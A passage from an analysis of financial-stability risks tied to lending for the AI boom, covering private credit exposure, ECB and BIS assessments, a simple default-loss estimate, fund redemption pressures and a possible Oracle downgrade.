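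The large companies' shareholders would take losses before most lenders, and most of the lenders can wait to be repaid. Pension funds and life insurers owe much of their money decades from now, so they have less need to sell in a panic than the investment vehicles of 2007 did. The ECB said earlier in 2026 that private credit funds have little debt of their own and mostly long-term funding, according to Ara, and that euro-area banks are much less exposed to private credit than they were to subprime mortgages. The ECB repeated in November that banks have no material exposure to a fall in AI-related assets.

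Private credit as a whole could probably absorb a bad outcome in AI. Universal Asset Owners cites a BIS estimate that lending to AI companies makes up 8 percent of it. If half of those loans defaulted and lenders recovered 40 percent, the loss would be

$$0.08 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 2.4\%$$

of all private credit. That would be painful but far from ruinous. Some funds would lose much more, though, because they specialize in AI, and the 8 percent may leave out loans to data-center vehicles.

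In January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) wrote in the BIS paper *Financing the AI boom* that the risks to the economy and the financial system "appear moderate", provided that AI companies met high earnings expectations. The five cloud companies' off-balance-sheet obligations have more than doubled since then, so that assessment now deserves less weight.

The contained outcome also depends on investors not rushing to withdraw their money. Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, warned of "a surge in investment fund redemptions" and forced sales if opinion on AI changes abruptly, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *ECB says financial system recalls subprime bubble that sparked 2008 crisis* (2026). If investors withdrew 10 percent of a $10 billion bond fund, the manager would have to raise $1 billion quickly. The manager would be more likely to sell Microsoft's bonds than a private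 loan to a data center in Texas, because the bonds are easier to sell. Losses elsewhere would then lower the prices of even the safest bonds. Banks would be affected too, since the ECB notes that they have strong links with these funds.

If S&P cut Oracle's rating to junk, the downgrade could set off forced selling even if Oracle was still paying its debts and rent. Developers with Oracle as their tenant would then find it harder to refinance their loans.
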